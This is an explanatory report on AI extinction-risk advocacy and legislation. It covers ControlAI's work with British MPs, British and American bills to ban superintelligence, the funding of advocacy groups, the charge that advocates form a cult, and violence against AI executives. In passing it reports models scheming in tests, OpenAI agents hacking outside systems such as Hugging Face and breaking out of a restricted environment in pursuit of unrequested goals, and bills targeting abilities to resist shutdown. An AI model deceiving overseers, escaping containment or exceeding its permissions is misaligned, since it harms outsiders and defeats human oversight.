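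The evidence that ControlAI used its staff unusually well is also weaker than it looks. ControlAI gained the support of about 31 parliamentarians a year for each person working on Parliament. The figure for Zero Hour is 22 if it had two people doing this work, or 45 if it had one. But Zero Hour could also ask more than 75,000 registered supporters to write to their MPs.

ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour. Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, whereas most legislators had never heard anyone argue seriously that AI might kill everyone. The evaluators found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had previously signed a statement about extinction from AI, Ted Lieu, though their search was not exhaustive. The comparison suggests that a small team can quickly get British lawmakers to endorse an unfamiliar and alarming idea,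 but it isn't evidence that those lawmakers will change the law. Friends of the Earth's campaign led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and ControlAI has not yet achieved anything similar.

### What a signature shows about belief

García Martínez describes the signatories as having acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk, but the wording of the statement they signed does not require them to share that concern. The first part reports what scientists and executives have said, and the report is accurate even if they are wrong. The second part makes a prediction about security, which someone could agree with because they fear a superintelligence controlled by China. The third part calls for regulation that Labour promised in 2024, so a Labour MP could sign it out of loyalty to the manifesto.

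García Martínez also warns other campaigners that parliamentarians are too polite to call an idea stupid, and recommends judging them by what they do afterwards. A signature is better evidence than a compliment, because a journalist or voter may ask the lawmaker to defend it. But signing takes only a moment, and many signed after hearing one side of a technical argument for less than an hour. Lawmakers who agreed to meet were also probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails.

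Signatories' later actions are better evidence of their views than their signatures. The evaluators counted 20 public statements about extinction from superintelligence that resulted from ControlAI's briefings. Even if each came from a different person, that would be fewer than one signatory in six. Lawmakers who write legislation or make speeches on the subject have probably thought about it for longer, and have risked more of their reputation on it. A signature reliably shows that a politician will support regulation and let campaigners link their name to the word "extinction", but it is weak evidence of how likely that politician thinks extinction is.

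### The British proposals

The first attempt to turn this support into law came in March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity. ControlAI helped draft the amendment. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State could do so only if an important computer network had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to the breach, and the result threatened catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption of essential services. Data centres would have to install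 the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The Secretary of State would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could challenge it in the High Court.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the power would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment's text makes that doubtful, because it applies to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A superintelligence still in private testing would not seem to qualify, and the minister would have to wait until it had helped to compromise a network. The amendment's reporting provision comes closer to Miotti's purpose, because it would require ministers to tell Parliament every six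 months about possible causes of an emergency, including the development of "superintelligent AI".

The government did not endorse the amendment. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists it among the clauses grouped for debate in the Commons on June 16. MPs voted down three other amendments that day and passed the bill without voting on Sobel's, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

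On September 8 Sobel went much further and introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The purposes of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* include preventing anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom and setting up powers to monitor and control AI. This would close the gap in the earlier amendment, because the government could act before a system existed.

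Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to ask Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Their letter is stronger evidence of concern than ControlAI's original statement because they asked for a ban, not just regulation. Sobel had argued in July that superintelligence should be a national security priority, and that delaying international talks would make it harder to keep control of AI.

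The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on November 13. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that private members' bills very rarely become law, so this one has little chance without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue.

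On November 19, Lake, one of Sobel's co-sponsors in March, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. He wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, limits on what he called runaway machine intelligence, and British leadership of international talks. Burnham already wanted such talks but has not endorsed a ban.

### Jacob Coxon's warning and the reaction in Congress

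Some American legislators were uneasy well before September. At a House roundtable on April 16, 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether people in the AI race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, did not trust Congress to put safeguards in place and feared finding "the house is on fire" in ten years. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account on the website of Rep. Dave Min, who also took part, includes a dissenting view from Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank. He did not expect AI to kill people but still wanted the government to pay for serious safety research.

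On September 8, the day Sobel introduced his bill in London, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had been a researcher for four months. He gave up his shares when he left, and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could come in the next few years.

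Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, then called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington had to wake up. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

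They disagreed about what to do. Lieu promoted a bill requiring developers to give AI systems a "kill switch" that a person could use to turn them off. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, also wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and wanted prudent, deliberate lawmaking. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had privately suggested one to the House Democratic leaders, but some colleagues worried that it would take work away from existing committees.

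Congressional leaders showed much less urgency. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, planned a vote the following week on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting broader regulation of AI. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party won a majority. Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to deal with in 2027. President Trump said he did not share the researchers' concerns.

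Coxon told the public what he said his colleagues believed, but did not reveal a new experiment or a hidden accident. His willingness to give up shares made it harder to dismiss him as a salesman. The reaction is consistent with García Martínez's experience that lawmakers respond to insiders. But AI agents had recently hacked outside systems, including Hugging Face, and other safety researchers had resigned. Those events may have made legislators more receptive, so the whole reaction should not be attributed to his post.

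At least one senior Democrat, the party's top member on a House or Senate committee, had the opposite reaction, telling Solender of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said people who brought "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. But the lawmaker agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly because it would save the lawmaker's own staff from having to learn so much about AI.

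Solender spoke to this lawmaker on condition of anonymity, so readers cannot tell from the remark how many colleagues agree. It does show that campaigners can lose credibility by talking about extinction. They might easily miss this, because a lawmaker who thinks less of them for making extreme predictions may still thank them politely. This lawmaker was still willing to support a committee on AI, so rejecting the prediction need not mean rejecting oversight.

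### The American bills

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced the most drastic bill before Coxon resigned. They announced it on September 3, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and published it on September 23.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The government would use international agreements and export controls to try to stop other countries from doing so. Companies would have to pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People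 who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

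These definitions could cover far more than machines vastly smarter than humans. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording also covers AGI. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the ban might apply to a product already on sale. The ban on deception might also apply to existing models, since models were already scheming in 2024 in the tests ControlAI described to British lawmakers.

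Sanders has compared the danger from AI to the Chernobyl disaster and a global pandemic, and besides extinction he worries about democracy and the financial system. Several AI company employees endorsed his bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current course, although he was not speaking for his employer. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

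Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, also on September 3. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams contrasted it with the Sanders-Casar bill because companies could ignore the guidelines.

Three other proposals fall between these two. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, establish tests for frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. As of December 4, none had become law.

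The FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards, even in its revised form. Companies might therefore struggle to predict what would lead the government to block a model, which was Anthropic's complaint about the export controls in June. The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, is closer to licensing because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the June executive order, by contrast, developers can decline testing.

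The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it has a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice dangerous behaviour before a model is released. It would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which is the closest any of the three comes to a pause. Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If Coxon's colleagues are right that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that delay would use up much of the time left.

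## The charge that AI risk advocates are a cult or a lobby

Some critics tell policymakers that AI risk advocates are paid lobbyists, a cult, or both. A legislator who believes this can ignore the advocates without studying their arguments. The senior Democrat who thought Jacob Coxon was wrong, by contrast, only disputed a prediction.

### Who made the charge

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies, wrote in June 2023 that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult". His essay appeared on the firm's website, a16z, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

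That October, Politico's journalists made a more familiar complaint, reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) retold this in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* as a story about special interests influencing government from the inside. In Lazzaro's account, Politico's sources objected to a conflict of interest, and the word "cult" does not appear.

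Days later Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" with a much longer list of enemies. According to 404 Media, he named "existential risk", sustainability and tech ethics as parts of a "mass demoralization campaign" and wrote that impeding AI was "a form of murder". *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) criticized the manifesto as counterproductive.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, brought the charge into government, speaking as both an official and an investor. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he blamed public distrust of AI in November 2025 on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from effective altruism. Roytburg does not quote him using the word "cult". Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic and is closer to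 a rival campaigner than to a neutral scholar. Pete Hegseth later attacked effective altruism too, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and technology investor, told "the doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, said the doomers' ideas "do have consequences", NonZero Newsletter reported. The investor Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, blamed a "billion-dollar ideology". Brooke Jenkins, the city's district attorney, complained of "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without naming any group. None of these quoted remarks includes the word "cult".

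These critics say that a few donors have bought the movement, that it serves established AI companies, that it works like a cult, and that its rhetoric causes violence.

### The donors and the fellowships

A handful of people have paid for much of this work. Weiss-Blatt estimates that Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Bankman-Fried's giving ended when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and he was later convicted of fraud. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is "by far" the largest donor. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute is the largest funder even of Pause AI, which has local chapters and volunteers.

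Such money can place experts in government through fellowships. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies, so an office gains an expert it could not otherwise afford, at the funder's expense.

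Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by Moskovitz and his wife, added $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

Fellows funded by Open Philanthropy have worked close to the people who write AI law. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading the Senate's work on AI with three other senators. Politico found that each of the three had a fellow paid by Open Philanthropy, as did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Fellows' influence can continue after their placements end. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages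 donors to support Horizon, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the host office choose each fellow's work. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

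One case shows how hard it is to trace a fellow's influence. A Horizon fellow was in the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, when it drafted letters with Democrat Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. In August 2025 Banks introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Many effective altruists want tight controls on chip exports, but so do many senators who are simply worried about China. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

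Horizon's money has clearly bought access. It has probably also affected which subjects get expert attention, since most fellows know about AI or biotechnology, and an office with a free expert on a subject is likely to do more work on it. But there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy told the fellows what to write, and members of Congress can ignore the fellows' advice.

Sacks went further and argued that the donors had bought public opinion. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. The gap is weak evidence for this, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a government policy. Americans' fears also differ from the donors'. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI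 safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

Advocacy groups can buy attention, though. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid someone else to make received 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its video makers to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, a topic that could include job losses as well as extinction.

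It is harder to buy belief than publicity. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Some people who do believe it have lost money by saying so, as Coxon did when he gave up his shares.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested. Weiss-Blatt's own map contains hundreds of separate organisations, though such organisations can still depend on one donor's approval. Adelstein's better reply is that some rich people's belief that AI might cause extinction is no argument against the possibility.

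### What the industry spends

The critics' side also has plenty of money. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, Lazzaro noted, though only part of this concerned AI. Technology companies and investors have since set up super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, has received money from Andreessen's firm and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. A month later Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

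| Who paid or raised the money | What it was for | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried | Work on existential risk from AI, by Weiss-Blatt's estimate | More than $1 billion | Many years, up to 2025 |
| Good Ventures | The Horizon Institute | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| Future of Life Institute | AI safety content online | $100,000 a month, planned | From 2025 |
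| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 |
| Five large technology companies | Federal lobbying on all subjects | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |
| Leading the Future | Elections | $125 million | 2025 |

The two sides' totals are not directly comparable, because the $1 billion covers many years and includes technical research, while Leading the Future raised its money in one year to influence elections. The industry's super PAC had a large advantage in direct politics at the start of 2026, and much of the money on the other side came from an AI company. The advocates' donors spent earlier and more patiently, on institutes, grants and careers. Nearly everyone who offers politicians advice about AI is paid by somebody, so distrusting advice for that reason would mean distrusting almost all of it.

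### Whether the warnings help AI companies

Andreessen used Prohibition to explain regulatory capture. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it ruined lives, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. In his view, sincere believers in AI risk were the Baptists, and the bootleggers were companies that would gain if regulation kept out competitors. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the American banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. He added that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" was probably a bootlegger too.

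Politico's sources feared that talk of distant risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. They expected the warnings to produce too little regulation, whereas Andreessen expected too much. Both could be right only if Congress passed a law that shut out new companies without restricting existing ones.

There were good reasons for suspicion in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement. Altman had also recommended licensing to the Senate that May, and a rich company could have obtained a license more easily than a new one. The advocates' donors had ties to the companies too. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Andreessen also had an interest, because he invests in the kind of start-up that a licensing system might exclude.

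The companies' later behaviour fits the charge less well. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology now accuse the "doomers" of impeding American progress. The leading companies would have little reason to fund such attacks if fear of extinction were useful to them. The advocates' demands have changed too. The British and American bills would ban superintelligence, which the leading companies are racing to build, so they would not give those companies a protected market for it.

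The super PACs have therefore narrowed the accusation to Anthropic, which they say would benefit from the rules the advocates want. Anthropic replies that governments should scrutinise every AI company more closely, including itself. Its gift to Public First Action shows that it will spend money to promote regulation, but the motive could be sincere worry or the hope of a commercial advantage. Any advantage has limits, since the government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026. Someone worried about regulatory capture should look at what a particular bill requires, and whether a small company could afford to comply, instead of guessing at its supporters' motives.

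Some advocates think their colleagues are too close to the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denied that the warnings were meant to help the companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many people in AI safety were too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies. A campaigner who takes no money from the industry might still favour voluntary testing over a ban because they hope to work at Anthropic or have friends there.

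Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, says the money on both sides has polarised the subject. Hickok thinks policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, when they should pay more attention to civil rights. Politico's complaint about distraction is similar, but Hickok also blames the industry's money.

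### Whether the movement resembles a cult

Andreessen's evidence for a cult was mostly a comparison with millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform the world and reward the faithful. He copied a definition from Wikipedia and added notes in square brackets to show how AI risk fitted it. In these notes, the arrival of AI was the transformation, and bans or airstrikes on data centres were the dramatic events that might change its course. The comparison fits poorly on the fate of believers, because in most millenarian stories they survive into a purified world, while people who expect AI to kill everyone expect to die too. The only reward Andreessen named for them was to be "acknowledged to have been correct all along".

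Sociologists disagree about the word "cult", and many avoid it because it is pejorative. Janja Lalich, a sociologist who once belonged to a political cult, defines a cult in *Bounded Choice* (2004) as a group or movement held together by shared commitment to a charismatic leader. It has an ideology that promises complete transformation, and it requires a high level of personal commitment from its members. She looks for four features: charismatic authority, a transcendent belief system, systems of control (rules and punishments) and systems of influence (the social pressure that makes people conform).

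AI risk advocates are a poor match for a cult built around a charismatic leader. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has devoted readers and founded the institute that became MIRI. But many people who fear extinction from AI disagree with him about how likely it is and what to do about it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made their reputations in computer science long before they began warning about AI, and neither answers to him. The movement has no overall organization that could expel a member.

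The advocates' beliefs fit the description of a cult better. Many think they live at the most important moment in history and that a small number of people may decide whether humanity survives. This can give a person's life a purpose, much as a religion does, and make ordinary objections seem trivial. Andreessen also complained that the theory was unscientific because its holders could not say what would prove it wrong. That is a fair objection to a confident prediction of extinction, which nobody can test beforehand, but it is less fair to the claims on which the prediction depends. Researchers can test whether models deceive their overseers or break out of a restricted environment, and OpenAI's agents did the latter in July 2026. Those agents were not alive, but they worked together towards something nobody had asked them to do, which weakens Andreessen's argument that AI would not try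 to kill people because it was not alive and had no goals.

The movement's controls on its members look like those of ordinary political campaign groups. Pause AI vets its volunteers and closely manages its public messages. Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, says she threw out two activists because they wanted to break the law. A cult would also punish dissent or make it hard to leave, but Horizon's fellows have criticised the movement's central argument in print without apparent penalty.

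Social pressure is a more serious concern, especially around San Francisco. The rationalist community, which grew out of Yudkowsky's writing about how to reason better, overlaps with effective altruism and AI safety organisations. Some people find their friends, housing, partners and jobs in the same circle, and a newcomer who annoys an important person could lose several of these at once. In February 2023 Time magazine reported seven women's accounts of misconduct in and around effective altruism, ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Such abuse occurs in many professions and does not make the movement a cult, but it is harder to report when colleagues are also landlords and partners.

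A few small groups on the fringe come much closer to Lalich's definition. Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation with early ties to effective altruism, wrote in 2021 about intense psychological sessions with colleagues and lasting distress after leaving. The blogger Ziz LaSota came to the Bay Area because of AI risk, but turned against MIRI and an allied organisation that taught reasoning skills, and protested at that organisation's retreat in 2019. Press reports link people in the group around LaSota to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont.

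Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community, asked in Asterisk magazine in 2025 why the community had produced several such groups. Brennan's explanations included isolation from outsiders, long hours spent analysing one another's minds, and the belief that members might save the world. That belief is common in AI safety, so the movement bears some responsibility for watching how it affects vulnerable people. But a legislator can learn almost nothing about a briefing from ControlAI from the crimes committed by members of LaSota's group, which regarded the main AI risk organisations as enemies.

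The fear is also too common among AI researchers to be just a cult's belief. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, has also received money from Open Philanthropy.

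The Philadelphia Inquirer, by contrast, reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. This can be consistent with the survey, because a researcher may think extinction possible without thinking it imminent. The survey supports advocates who call extinction a risk worth reducing, but not those who call it nearly certain.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a different criticism of the movement. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group effective altruism and rationalism with five other ideologies, including transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. They trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same utopian hopes drive the race to build AGI. On their account, people who expect AGI to save humanity and people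 who fear it will destroy humanity belong to the same movement, and both neglect harm to marginalised people now. They would prefer AI systems with narrow, defined purposes that engineers can test.

This criticism is awkward for Andreessen because it also covers his hope that AI will transform civilisation. It explains why so many builders of AI talk like the people who want to stop them, and why Tallinn could both invest in Anthropic and pay for warnings about AI. It is less useful for judging the risk, because an idea with ugly origins can still be correct. Someone might also reach the idea another way, as a senator might after reading about the break-in at Hugging Face.

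Adelstein laughed at the comparison with a religion and said that a cult devoted to "doing altruism effectively and saving 50,000 lives a year" would be quite a cult. His reply doesn't fully answer the charge, because a movement can save lives through its charities and still contain a few dangerous groups.

### Whether the rhetoric causes violence

The Altman attack is the main evidence for this claim. According to an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to the top of a gate. About 80 minutes later, he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

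Police found kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document on Moreno-Gama. In the first part he urged others to kill and listed what appeared to be the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He called the second "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman. The affidavit does not mention any organisation. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

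Tan calls him a member of Pause AI, but the group denies this. He had joined its public server on the chat service Discord two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, according to Pause AI. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". He also joined an online forum run by a more radical group, Stop AI, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after being told it would. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police later looked for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him.

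If the document is his, the fear of extinction clearly influenced his choice of target. It is much harder to know whether he would have attacked someone else if he had never heard of AI risk. Weiss-Blatt, who read some of his posts, concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalised him over a long period, and argues that it can do this to anxious young people even without any call for violence. This is plausible, but we can't tell how often it happens from the case of one man with a serious mental illness. His lawyer also has a reason to emphasise the illness.

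The case of Sam Kirchner is more troubling for the movement, because he had been a leader. He and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after Elmore threw them both out of Pause AI. In November 2025 he allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains nonviolent.

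Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it was easy to confuse people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate or pause it. He thinks governments should listen to the second group. In his account, the Luddites of nineteenth-century England turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines disrupting their lives. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made a similar case for her group, saying that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Kirchner reportedly tired of nonviolent organising, but many other members did not.

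Some advocates accept part of the criticism. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thought it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

The critics object to dramatic language about death, but they apply that standard unevenly. The objection would also apply to calling the regulation of AI a form of murder, and to AI executives, including Altman, who have said that the technology might cause disaster. Andreessen accused advocates of wanting airstrikes on data centres, referring to an essay Yudkowsky wrote for Time in March 2023. Yudkowsky did write that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban, but he was describing how states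 might enforce a treaty, not inviting individuals to attack anyone.

Much of the hostility to AI has nothing to do with extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Gibson found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University counted at least six threats or acts of harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres in the previous year. Residents object to these buildings mainly because of noise and electricity bills, so toning down warnings about superintelligence would not make them less angry.

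### What police and intelligence agencies have written

American prosecutors left the question of motive open. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials.

Other agencies have begun to write about "anti-tech extremism". The phrase appears in unpublished reports that circulated among the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centres, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. Tom's Hardware quotes a warning from New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau that AI's development over the next five years might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist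 activity". The bureau was forecasting unrest in the city, and it also had in mind people who fear for their jobs.

According to Attack of the Fanboy, a website that retold WIRED's reporting on the leaked documents, the New York report warns that one small group on the rationalist fringe, LaSota's followers, could inspire others with paranoid views about AI. The word "cult" does not appear in the FBI affidavit, the US attorney's announcement or the published extracts from the leaked reports, so there is no good evidence that any security body has described AI risk advocates that way.

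The new category could still harm peaceful campaigners, because it covers so many kinds of people that someone complaining about a power bill could end up in the same file as someone planning an attack. Tom's Hardware observes that the New York report seems to combine different ideologies, ordinary concerns and even jokes on social media. According to a document obtained by Sledge and Biddle (2026) for *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, police in Philadelphia have scanned social media for posts opposing AI data centres.

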